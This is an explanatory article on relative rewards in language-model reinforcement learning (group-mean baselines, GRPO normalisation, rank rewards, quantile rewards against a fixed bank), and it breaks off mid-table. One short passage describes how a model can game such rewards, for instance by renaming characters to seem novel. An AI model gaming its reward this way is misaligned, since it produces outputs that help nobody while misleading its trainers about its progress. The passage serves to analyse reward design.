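# Rewards defined relative to other outputs: group averages, ranks, novelty, diversity and consensus

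## What a relative reward is

A relative reward is a training reward whose value for one output also depends on other outputs. Such rewards are used in reinforcement learning and related areas of machine learning. The system produces an output, such as a game move, a packing plan or an answer to a question. A scoring rule then assigns it a number, called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more common. The simplest rewards are absolute, which means they depend only on the output being scored. For example, a program that passes eight of ten tests gets 0.8, regardless of how other programs do. Under a relative reward, the same program might get a high reward if the others pass three tests and zero if they pass all ten.

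An absolute reward r(y) depends only on the output y. A relative reward r(y; S) also depends on a reference set S, the outputs against which the scoring rule compares y, so the same y can receive a different reward if S changes.

### How a reward changes a model

Researchers call the model they are training the "policy". Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and sampling means drawing one answer at random according to those probabilities. Two samples for the same prompt therefore often differ, which makes it possible to compare them.

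The policy gradient is a standard way of turning rewards into changes in the model. For each sampled output, the training program works out which small adjustment of the model's parameters would make that output more likely, and then multiplies the adjustment by a score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the update in essentially this form:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

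Here x is the prompt, π(y | x) is the policy's probability of output y, the gradient ∇ log π is the direction that raises this probability, and A is the score. The output becomes more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

Using the reward itself as A works badly. Suppose four sampled answers get rewards of 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. All four are positive, so the update pushes up the probability of every answer, including the worst. Because probabilities must sum to one, the better answers still gain probability over the worse ones across a great many samples. But with only a handful of samples, much of the change depends on which answers happened to be drawn.

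The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, a value near the expected reward. Reward minus baseline is called the advantage, and it takes the place of A. With a baseline of 0.5, the four answers get +0.1, −0.3, −0.1 and +0.3, so the update now pushes the two weaker ones down. Raising one output's probability must lower the probability of others, so the directions ∇ log π cancel when averaged over everything the policy might produce. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the output therefore leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces the noise in individual updates.

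Something has to supply the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older and widely used method, trains a second network to predict it, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a language model for mathematics, dropped the second network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The basic step is short. Sample K outputs for the same prompt, score each one, and subtract the mean score of the group:

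A_k = r_k − (r_1 + … + r_K) / K

In its original form, GRPO also divides the result by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64. The leave-one-out baseline is similar to GRPO's, but it averages only the rewards of an output's groupmates, the other K−1 outputs in its group. The answer above with a reward of 0.6 then gets 0.6 − 0.467 ≈ +0.133, which is K/(K−1) times the GRPO figure before division by the standard deviation.

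Group-relative methods are now the default for reinforcement learning on language models, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all such training therefore compares outputs, but often only the advantage is relative, and the underlying reward can be as absolute as whether the final answer is correct. Gao and colleagues study the stronger case, in which each output's reward depends on the other outputs in its group even before a baseline is subtracted. Ordinary rewards are the special case without that dependence. The distinction matters because the argument that subtracting a baseline is harmless relies on the assumption that an output does not affect the rewards of the others in its group.

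### What can serve as the reference set

The current group is the reference set that takes the least extra compute, since its outputs already exist. It also changes during training, because the other outputs in the group improve as the policy does.

A second option is to compare an output with the model's own past. Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Ranked Reward*, trained an agent to pack items into the smallest possible bin. They set a threshold at a percentile of the scores from its 250 most recent games (the 75th, in their best training runs), and gave a new game +1 if it beat the threshold and −1 if it fell short. They settled ties at random so the agent could not keep collecting +1 without improving, but a perfect packing always earned +1. Other methods use a longer record, such as an archive (a stored selection of past behaviours) or a running count of how often the agent has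 visited each situation.

A fixed bank comes from an earlier model and never changes. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) sampled outputs from a frozen copy of the model before training, scored them once, and rewarded each training output by the share of that bank that scored no higher. They call this an absolute reward and keep the word "relative" for differences between two paired outputs. Their usage is reasonable because once S is frozen, r(y; S) is a function of y alone. But the reward is still relative to the outputs in the bank, since the same output would have received a higher reward if the bank had been weaker.

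The remaining option is an opponent that is itself learning. The classic case is self-play, in which a game-playing program trains against itself. Its appeal, according to Laterre and colleagues, is that the opponent is well matched. Against a very weak or very strong opponent, every strategy gets the same result, so the agent can't learn from it what to change. Their own threshold was meant to provide similarly well-matched opposition in a single-player game. Nash learning from human feedback applies a version of self-play to language models. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe it in the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a policy scores well when a model of human preferences predicts that people would prefer its answers to those of a second policy, which is training at the same time to win the same contest.

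A relative reward is nonstationary because the groups, past outputs and learning opponents used for comparison change during training, which changes the reward for an identical output. For example, when the earlier answer worth 0.6 is grouped with answers that score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the group mean is 0.5 and the answer gets +0.1. If the other answers later score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the mean is 0.75 and the same answer gets −0.15.

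Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, discuss a clear example, a bonus of β/√N for reaching a place that the agent has reached N times so far. With β set to 1, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1, though the place has not changed. They point out that the standard convergence results in reinforcement learning assume a fixed reward, and that the agent usually has no access to the counts. Without the counts, the agent sees only that the reward drifts. They note the same difficulty when several agents learn together, since each one's reward depends on others that are still changing.

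Drift can be useful, though. Ranked Reward depends on it because the threshold rises as the agent improves, which keeps the task hard.

### One output, five rewards

The reference set determines which outputs a given output is compared with. The designer must also choose how to compare them. Most comparisons use distance from the mean, rank, difference from the other outputs, or agreement with them. The examples below apply each comparison to a single output of quality 0.6.

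| Reference set | Comparison | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Groupmates of quality 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 | Distance from the group mean of 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Fixed bank in which nine of ten outputs are worse | Rank, as the share of the bank beaten | 0.9 |
| Recent performance, with a threshold of 0.7 | Rank, as pass or fail | −1 |
| Groupmates, two of whom gave the same answer | Difference, as the share of groupmates unlike it | 1/3 |
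| The same groupmates | Agreement with the majority answer | 1 |

All of these numbers are correct. The output is slightly better than its group, far better than an old model, and worse than the agent's recent standard. The last two rows necessarily conflict, because the more common an answer is, the less it differs from the others. Neither row measures quality, so the three outputs in that group of four that share an answer would get the full agreement reward even if the answer were wrong.

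Designers therefore tend to combine a difference score with something else. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies it by quality, which would give the output in the table a reward of 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.2.

### Why compare at all

Sometimes rewards have no absolute scale. Much of the human feedback used to train language models consists of choices between two answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of such choices, the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the predictions. Zeng and colleagues observe that preference data therefore do not determine a unique reward function unless someone fixes the reward of a reference answer in advance.

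Pooling several people's preferences can produce a cycle even when each person is consistent. In an example adapted from Zeng and colleagues, one person ranks three answers C, A, B, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them A, B, C. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No assignment of scores to the answers can reproduce that cycle, but a win rate against a stated opponent is still well defined.

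A comparison can also reduce noise, for the same reason a baseline does, but only when the reference set comes from the same task. GRPO meets this condition because every output in a group answers the same prompt. Ranked Reward does not fully meet it, since Laterre and colleagues acknowledge that a game may fall below the threshold only because its problem was hard, which penalizes good play. They tried having the agent play each game several times and saw no improvement, probably because their packing problems were all about equally hard. They would expect repeated play to help on problems of mixed difficulty.

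A reward that scores each output separately also can't measure goals such as variety, which is a property of a group of outputs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with four jokes about programming, two of which rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each joke's score is the fraction of the other three that it differs from, so the two "bug" jokes score 2/3 and the other two score 1. Designers care about variety partly because reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a language model's outputs.

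Relative rewards discard information about how good the outputs are in absolute terms. Four outputs that all deserve a score of 0.9 and four that all deserve 0.1 all get a reward of zero once the group mean is subtracted. Matrenok and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that learn from pairs. Both outputs in a pair may be better than anything the model currently tends to produce, but training will still make one of them less likely. I find this objection persuasive when a trustworthy absolute score exists, as it does for code with a test suite, but much less so when the only data are people's choices.

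### Measuring a set of outputs

If variety is a property of a set of outputs, it must be measured over the set. The simplest such measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 2021 work on code generation, which used it only for evaluation, and says others later adopted it as a training objective. A model that solves a problem on one try in five has a pass@1 of 0.2 and a pass@5 of about 0.67. Training that only concentrates the model on solutions it could already find easily will raise pass@1 much more than pass@k at large k.

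*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,100 prompts with no single correct answer, such as a request for a riddle or for the name of an African capital. The model answers each prompt ten times and is scored on two measures. Distinct answers is the number of meaningfully different answers among the ten. Utility is a weighted average of the answers' quality on a ten-point scale. Repeats count as zero, and each answer has 0.8 times the weight of the one before, on the assumption that a user may stop reading. Ten copies of one perfect answer would score 1 for distinct answers and about 2.2 for utility, out of a possible 10 on each. Gao and colleagues measured 4.33 distinct answers and a utility of 4.01 for Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized open model, before they trained it further.

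### Three questions about any relative reward

What the model learns depends on the reference set. Comparing its outputs with a fixed bank of its earlier ones trains it to improve on them, while a difference score trains it to produce outputs unlike the others in the group, which may not be what the designer wanted.

A reward that shrinks as the model improves can keep a task challenging, but it can also penalise an output that was good earlier in training and is no worse now.

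A model can game a relative reward in two ways. It can change its output in a way that scores well in the comparison but helps nobody, such as by repeating a story's plot with new names for the characters. Zhang and colleagues count the two stories as one answer, but a cruder measure of difference would not. The second way is specific to relative rewards. The score can rise because the reference set got worse, while the output stayed the same.

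## Scoring an output against its group's average

When a checker marks each answer to a maths problem 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is absolute and only the advantage is relative. Suppose the K answers to one prompt have rewards with mean m and standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around m. The three usual formulas for the advantage of answer i are:

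GRPO: A_i = (r_i − m) / σ

RLOO: A_i = r_i − (mean reward of the other K−1 answers)

Dr. GRPO: A_i = r_i − m

RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, combines the leave-one-out baseline with REINFORCE, the original policy-gradient method. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes GRPO's divisions by σ and by the length of the answer. A small change in the learning rate (the setting for step size) cancels the constant factor K/(K−1) between RLOO and Dr. GRPO, so the choice that matters is whether to divide by σ.

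### Why the subtraction is harmless

With absolute rewards, unlike diversity rewards, groupmates' scores do not depend on the output being scored, so they make a harmless baseline. To see why, hold the other K−1 answers fixed and call their mean reward b. Answer i is still a fresh draw from the policy, so the baseline's average contribution to its update is b times

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

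The sums run over every answer y the policy could give. The first step holds because ∇ log π is ∇π divided by π, and the last step holds because the probabilities sum to one for any parameters. Since this is true for any b, it is also true on average over all the other answers the policy might produce for the group.

A toy model with one parameter shows the cancellation. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability 0.25 and that raising the parameter makes a correct answer more likely. The gradient ∇ log π is then +0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. Its average over the model's answers is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.

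The group mean m does include the answer's own reward, but the only effect is the constant factor between Dr. GRPO and RLOO.

### A group of eight

With right-or-wrong rewards, σ is √(m(1−m)), where m is the share of correct answers. One correct answer in eight gives σ ≈ 0.331, and four give σ = 0.5. Each cell below shows the advantage of a correct answer, followed by the advantage of a wrong one.

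| Correct answers in the group | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 1.00, −0.14 | 0.875, −0.125 | 2.65, −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.57, −0.57 | 0.50, −0.50 | 1.00, −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.14, −1.00 | 0.125, −0.875 | 0.38, −2.65 |

In a group of eight outputs, a lone correct answer earns 1.75 times as much as one of four correct answers would if the score is the reward minus the group's average. Dividing that difference by the group's standard deviation raises the ratio to 2.65.

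For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a group's total effect on the model is a multiple of the average direction that makes the correct answers more likely minus the average direction that makes the wrong ones more likely. GRPO multiplies this difference by σ, and Dr. GRPO multiplies it by σ². An evenly split group therefore has the largest multiplier under both methods, but the group with one correct answer gets 66% of that maximum under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

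### What the division maximizes

Let p be the model's success rate on a prompt, meaning the probability that a sampled answer is correct. Without the division, the expected update follows ∇p, up to a constant, so training raises the average success rate across prompts. In a large group σ is close to √(p(1−p)), and GRPO's update is close to

∇p / √(p(1−p))

This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, whose derivative with respect to p is 2 × 1/√(1−p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1−p)). With the division, training therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) both derive this result.

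The new objective gives more weight to improvements when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. Raising the rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to 2 arcsin √p, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%, but going from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10. Each of these improvements adds the same 0.05 to the plain success rate.

Liu and colleagues call the effect a "question-level difficulty bias". The term is accurate if the goal is to maximize the average success rate, since dividing by σ gives a biased estimate of that gradient. It is less apt as a general criticism, because the update is roughly right for another objective with the same optimum, a model that gets every question right. Davis and Recht compare the choice of objective to picking a loss function for a classifier. They see no reason to prefer any such transformation to p itself, though they expect the best one to vary by task. Other transformations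 are already in use. For example, training only on a model's correct samples approximately maximizes log p, which gives even more weight to hard prompts but no extra weight to easy ones. GRPO also adds a small constant to σ, and the larger that constant, the closer the objective gets to p.

How much weight the division shifts depends on the prompts. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with success rates from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated that, with large groups, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. With groups of eight, a simulation gave a much smaller shift, from 14.3% to 17.0%, because small groups of attempts at these very hard or very easy prompts are often all right or all wrong.

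The original Dr. GRPO experiments don't show whether the shift is good or bad, because they removed the division by length and the division by σ at the same time. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths and got similar accuracy with much shorter wrong answers. Dividing by length by itself encourages long wrong answers, because it spreads the penalty for a longer answer over more words. Removing that division probably explains the shorter answers, so they provide little evidence about the effect of σ.

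### Groups that give no signal

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. For a group of K answers, each right with probability p, the chance of this is p^K + (1−p)^K, which is 43% for p = 0.1 and K = 8. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick put the average chance at 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64. Llama had solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never, and a larger group may not help at all on those.

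DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose outputs all receive the same reward and samples replacements, so that every group contributes to the update. But the remaining groups are an unrepresentative sample. At p = 0.1, discarding removes the 43% of groups that had no correct answer, which leaves the same number of correct answers spread over the other 57%. The average success rate in the retained groups is about 0.1/0.57, or 0.176, so the baseline overestimates the model's success rate on that prompt by about three quarters.

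*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) proves this. Among mixed groups with right-or-wrong rewards, the estimated advantage is on average too low when p is below one half, too high when p is above it, and correct when p equals one half. When p is below 1/K, the estimate is always too low, because a mixed group contains at least one correct answer and so its mean can't be less than 1/K. Dividing by σ does not remove the bias. The paper also states that the group mean is unbiased when silent groups stay in the calculation.

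The theorem is right, but it has less effect on training than the title suggests. Leaving out silent groups makes a prompt's average update larger without changing its direction, because their updates are exactly zero and the same total is divided among fewer groups. If the trainer redraws the same prompt until a mixed group appears, a prompt with p = 0.1 gets about 1.76 times as much weight, while the weight of one with p = 0.5 hardly changes. If the trainer moves on to fresh prompts instead, the hard prompt also appears in fewer batches, which cancels the extra weight.

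Yang and colleagues conclude the opposite, that training gives too little weight to correct answers on hard prompts. In their calculation, a correct answer's advantage at p = 0.1 and K = 8 averages 0.7875 when it should be 0.9. But the ratio of these two numbers is almost exactly 7/8, the constant factor by which Dr. GRPO's advantages differ from RLOO's on every prompt, easy or hard.

Their correction, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting, keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy over recent batches. If a group's success rate m is below C, the method treats the prompt as hard. It multiplies the advantages of correct answers by e^|m−C| and those of wrong answers by e^−|m−C|, and for easy prompts it does the reverse. It then scales both by a constant. Before that scaling, with C = 0.5 and one correct answer in eight, the correct answer's advantage is multiplied by 1.45 and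 the wrong answers' advantages by 0.69.

The method raised GRPO's average accuracy over five maths benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% on Qwen3-4B-Base, from 49.6% to 52.5% on the 8-billion-parameter version and from 25.7% to 27.1% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Two other group-based algorithms, including DAPO, gained between 0.9 and 2.7 points on the same models. On MATH500, one of the five benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model's gain came from the harder questions, with little change on the rest.

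These gains are good evidence that stronger rewards for rare successes help, but weaker evidence that the bias had limited GRPO's performance, because the correction is a difficulty weighting with a tunable scale and could work for reasons unrelated to the theorem. Replacing the running estimate C with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave 47.8% to 48.1% on the 4-billion-parameter model, so most of the improvement did not depend on tracking the model's progress.

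### Noisy scores and random outcomes

Dividing by σ causes the least trouble when answers are marked right or wrong. Many tasks have no checker, so a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) gives each answer a graded score. Those scores contain errors, and the division can magnify them. Suppose four answers score 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71. After division by σ, the best gets +1.41 and the worst −1.41, the same values they would get if the scores were 0.60, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.80. If the answers were equally good and the reward model was off by 0.01, GRPO trains on that error as strongly as it would on a real difference in quality.

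Li and colleagues tested this in their work on DARLING, a method that multiplies quality by diversity. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real users, with a reward model for quality. Removing the division from GRPO without a diversity term raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. The win rate on ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. The number of distinct answers out of ten rose only slightly, from 2.08 to 2.28.

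In DARLING, removing the division by σ raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 51.6% to 55.2% and the number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49, though the creative-writing score fell by about a point. It made little difference in maths, where rewards were exact right-or-wrong checks. This fits the explanation that dividing by σ amplifies noise in the rewards, since a checker that makes no errors adds no noise. With graded scores, a single outlier can also inflate σ and shrink the differences among the other answers, which is one reason to use ranks instead.

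Random outcomes cause more serious trouble, even when the checker is perfect. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This rule normally encourages accurate probabilities, because it heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong.

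Consider an event that happens 70% of the time, and a group in which half the predictions are 0.7 and half are 0.9. When the event happens, 0.9 scores 0.25 higher than 0.7. When it doesn't, 0.9 scores 1.10 lower. Without the division, the average advantage of predicting 0.9 is about −0.08, so training favours the correct prediction of 0.7. The division rescales the advantage of 0.9 to +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, which removes the larger penalty for overconfidence. The average advantage of predicting 0.9 is then 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training favours 0.9.

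The experiments match this arithmetic. On synthetic data, GRPO drove predictions to the highest or lowest probability available. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both experiments, yes-or-no accuracy was nearly the same with and without the division, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the fault.

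This result also limits Davis and Recht's argument that every version has the same optimum, because they assume that an answer is simply right or wrong. When outcomes are random and the reward is graded, the division can change which answer is best, and more training makes the problem worse.

### When division is defensible

The best argument for the division is about step size. Where the slope of a prompt's objective changes quickly, a long step can overshoot, so the step should be short. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) proved that this curvature is at most a constant times p(1−p) in a simplified model with one correct answer per prompt. Prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves therefore have little curvature and can take longer steps, which dividing by σ gives them.

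They also proved a faster convergence guarantee for GRPO than for the undivided update whenever σ, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. In a run on a 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell to about 0.19. The proof assumes that updates for different prompts don't interfere. They measured this and found it nearly true at the start of training and less so later.

Their experiments support the division, but only in some conditions. On grade-school maths with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and groups of eight, the methods performed similarly for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, GRPO's training accuracy was about 3 points higher than the undivided version's on easier problems and about 7 points higher on harder ones, and the gap narrowed after that. On a 7-billion-parameter model that had already solved most of its training problems, the division made no detectable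 difference.

Bay and Yearick found a similar pattern in a simulation of 6,000 prompts. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without. On its own, this is weak evidence because each simulated prompt had its own separate parameter, so progress on one could never harm another. The division also at least doubles every step at a given learning rate, since σ is never above 0.5 for right-or-wrong rewards, and the longer steps could account for some of the lead. The language-model experiments address this concern about step size. Ge and colleagues also tried dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which lengthens all steps equally, and on the smaller model this did worse than dividing prompt by prompt.

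Dividing by the group's standard deviation is defensible when an exact checker marks answers to questions with definite solutions, and the prompts vary in difficulty, with many still unsolved. The designer must also want to give hard prompts extra weight and accept that nearly solved prompts get it too. For scores from a noisy reward model, subtracting the mean without dividing is the better default. For predictions of random events, the designer should leave out the division.

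## Scoring by rank or by wins

One extreme score can distort the advantages of a whole group. Suppose four outputs score 1, 2, 3 and 100. Their mean is 26.5 and their standard deviation is 42.4, so GRPO gives the output that scored 3 an advantage of −0.55, although it beat two of the other three. If the top output had scored 4 instead of 100, the same output would have received +0.45.

Scoring each output by its rank removes this sensitivity, but the designer still has to decide which outputs to rank it against. These can come from the current batch, a fixed bank, the learner's recent past or opponents that are also learning, and the reward behaves very differently in each case.

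### Ranks within the current batch

Ranks have long been common in evolution strategies. An evolution strategy draws a generation of λ candidates at random from around its current best guess at a system's parameters, scores them, and shifts the guess towards those that did well. The update has the same form as the policy gradient, because each candidate's score multiplies the direction that would make that candidate more likely.

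Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, replace the score with a utility that depends only on rank. They call this fitness shaping, since "fitness" is the field's word for a score. If the best candidate has rank i = 1 and the worst has rank i = λ, the utility is

u_i = max(0, ln(λ/2 + 1) − ln i) / S − 1/λ

where S is the sum of the max(0, …) terms over the whole generation. Every candidate in the bottom half gets −1/λ, and the utility climbs steeply towards the top. Ackermann and Peluchetti (2026), in *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers*, give a simpler version, rank/N − 0.5, in which the lowest of N scores has rank 1.

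| Score | Standardized | rank/N − 0.5 | Utility u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.55 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| 100 | +1.73 | +0.50 | +0.48 |

Standardizing leaves almost no difference between the three lower outputs. Under rank/N − 0.5 they are evenly spaced, and the output that scored 3 now gets a positive reward.

Changing the scores without changing their order leaves the ranks, and therefore the update, the same. The designer can take logarithms, cube the scores or replace a top score of 100 with a million without affecting training. Standardized scores stay the same only if the designer adds a constant to every score or multiplies them all by the same positive number. Wierstra and colleagues found that the exact utility formula was not crucial, provided it depended on ranks and never gave a worse candidate a higher utility than a better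 one.

Ranks discard the size of each difference, which is sometimes what matters most. Even if the 100 was a genuine breakthrough, rank/N − 0.5 gives it only twice the reward of the output that scored 3. Ranks also change which gambles are worth taking. Suppose one strategy always scores 3, while another scores 100 one time in ten and 1 otherwise. The gamble averages 10.9 but loses nine comparisons out of ten, so a reward for winning comparisons favours the safe strategy.

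Ranks also don't fix the noise problem that comes with dividing by σ. Four answers that score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 get the same ranks as four that score 1, 2, 3 and 100. Even if the small differences are errors in the reward model, training treats them as a full ordering from best to worst. Ranks therefore work well against occasional extreme scores but help little when answers are nearly equal. Ackermann and Peluchetti tried both ranks and raw scores for every method on one set of standard test problems.

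### Ranks inside GRPO

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, brought ranks to the training of language models. Their concern was that reward models put no limit on their scores, which makes a group's mean and spread unstable. For tasks without a checker, they rank the K answers in a group from 1 (best) to K (worst) and set the reward to

(K − rank) / (K − 1)

The rewards run in equal steps from 1 down to 0, and GRPO then computes advantages from them as usual. Because the ranks in a group always have the same total, the average reward can't show whether the model is improving.

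In tests of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a writing benchmark, converting one reward model's scores to ranks raised the overall mark from 72.88 to 73.64, and converting another's raised it from 73.12 to 74.71. These comparisons are the fairest because the reward model stayed the same in each. A new reward model that reads four answers together and puts them in order produced a much higher mark of 81.33. That result is little evidence about the effect of using ranks, since the new model may be a better judge of writing.

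Niu and colleagues also use ranks to break ties between answers that a checker marks as equally right or equally wrong. The reward is then

correctness + 0.1 × tanh(K/rank − 1)

where correctness is 1 or 0, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The bonus never exceeds 0.1, so a wrong answer can't earn more than a right one. A group in which every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, now produces a signal. That matters because mixed groups fell below 40% of the total late in their ordinary GRPO training. In a group of eight, the bonus does more to separate weak answers than strong ones. First and second place differ by only 0.0005, while seventh and eighth differ by 0.014.

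Breaking ties can penalize correct answers. When all eight answers are correct, dividing by σ scales these small bonuses up into full-sized advantages, and the lowest-ranked answer gets about −1.6. Training would then make that correct answer less likely just because seven others ranked higher. Niu and colleagues prevent this by clipping advantages to at least −0.001 for correct answers and at most +0.001 for wrong ones. Training on an all-correct group then does almost nothing except make its better answers more likely, and training on an all-wrong group does almost nothing except make its worse answers less likely.

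With this reward, average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks rose from 53.4% under GRPO to 55.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 62.9% to 65.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. These gains can't be attributed to ranking alone, because the method also used the new reward model and ranked shorter correct answers above longer ones, neither of which ordinary GRPO does.

### Ranks against a fixed bank

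Comparing each answer with a fixed set of answers from the starting model makes its reward independent of the other answers in its group. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) does this by rewarding an answer by its quantile, the share of the fixed set that scored no higher. Matrenok and colleagues chose this reward because it solves a mathematical problem that had forced similar methods to learn from pairs of answers.

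The problem arises from a penalty that many training methods impose for moving too far from the starting model. If β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref is the starting model, R is the reward, and Z is the normalizing constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If Z were known, we could calculate how much more or less likely each answer should become, and training would be a simple regression towards that target, one answer at a time.

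For an ordinary reward, calculating Z means averaging exp(R/β) over every answer the starting model could give. A sample gives a very poor estimate because very rare answers with very high rewards dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculated that if rewards follow a standard bell curve and β is 0.1, a usable estimate takes about 10^40 samples. Methods that learn from pairs don't need to calculate Z because it cancels when they subtract one answer's formula from another's.

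Quantiles make Z easy to compute because their distribution is known in advance. Whatever the prompt, a tenth of the starting model's answers have a quantile below 0.1, half have one below 0.5, and so on evenly up to 1, as long as ties are rare. The average is therefore a simple integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203. The best answer should become e^10/2,203 ≈ 10 times as likely as it was, and a median answer about one-fifteenth as likely. Answers above roughly the 77th percentile should become more likely, and those below it less likely. The resulting policy is close to one that draws eleven answers from the starting model and keeps the best.

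Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs, training 225 models with each method. On programming problems, QRPO raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%, while the best pairwise method reached 30.2%. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, QRPO gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the highest length-corrected win rate, by 1.4 points on one training dataset and 2.8 on the other. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, QRPO led by 0.4 points on one dataset and tied with two of the pairwise methods on the other. The advantage is clearest on the programming task, where the tests give an absolute score that pairwise methods partly discard.

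### When the model outgrows the bank

A fixed bank of stored answers keeps the reward stationary, but every answer that beats the whole bank gets the same reward of 1, however good it is. Training reaches this limit sooner with a smaller bank. With 20 stored answers, an answer at the starting model's 99th percentile has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of beating all of them.

A larger bank gives a finer measurement but can't remove the ceiling. Moving from the starting model's 50th percentile to its 90th raises the reward by 0.4, while moving from the 99th to the 99.9th raises it by 0.009, however large the bank. Under GRPO, if every answer in a group beats the whole bank, the rewards are equal and the group provides no signal. The trainer can refresh the bank with newer answers, but that makes the reward nonstationary again.

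QRPO is less vulnerable than this suggests, because its penalty limits how far the model should move from the reference model. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy makes no answer more than about ten times as likely as it is under the reference model. Still, the experiments of Matrenok and colleagues show the effect of a saturated bank. When the training answers came from a stronger model, enlarging the bank barely changed the results, because those answers scored near or beyond the top of it. On one dataset, the best QRPO model used a bank of one answer per prompt, so the reward could only be 0 or 1. I suspect that much of the learning there came from imitating good answers, and that the reward mainly filtered out bad ones.

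Ties at the low end of the scale also cause a problem, because the quantile counts a tie as a win. If every program in the bank fails every test, a new program that also fails every test gets a reward of 1, the same as a program that solves the problem. Matrenok and colleagues derived a separate version of QRPO for rewards with only a few possible values, but they treated the share of tests passed as continuous.

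### Win rates and sharpening

A quantile is also a win rate, since it is the chance of matching or beating a random answer from the starting model. Maximizing it tends to concentrate the model on a narrow set of answers, an effect known as sharpening. In the example with β = 0.1, the median answer loses 93% of its probability. In November 2026, Matrenok and colleagues derived the best policy for a different goal, which is to maximize the expected win rate of the best of k answers. It is equivalent to

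π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = C + u^k/β

where u is the share of the new policy's own answers that score no higher than y. The trainer can calculate u from the answer's quantile in the bank. The constant C depends only on k and β and makes the probabilities sum to one. When k = 1, the formula reduces to QRPO's.

The table shows how many times as likely an answer becomes when β = 0.1.

| Answer's position among the starting model's answers | k = 1 | k = 4 |
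|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.0005 | 0.51 |
| Median | 0.07 | 0.56 |
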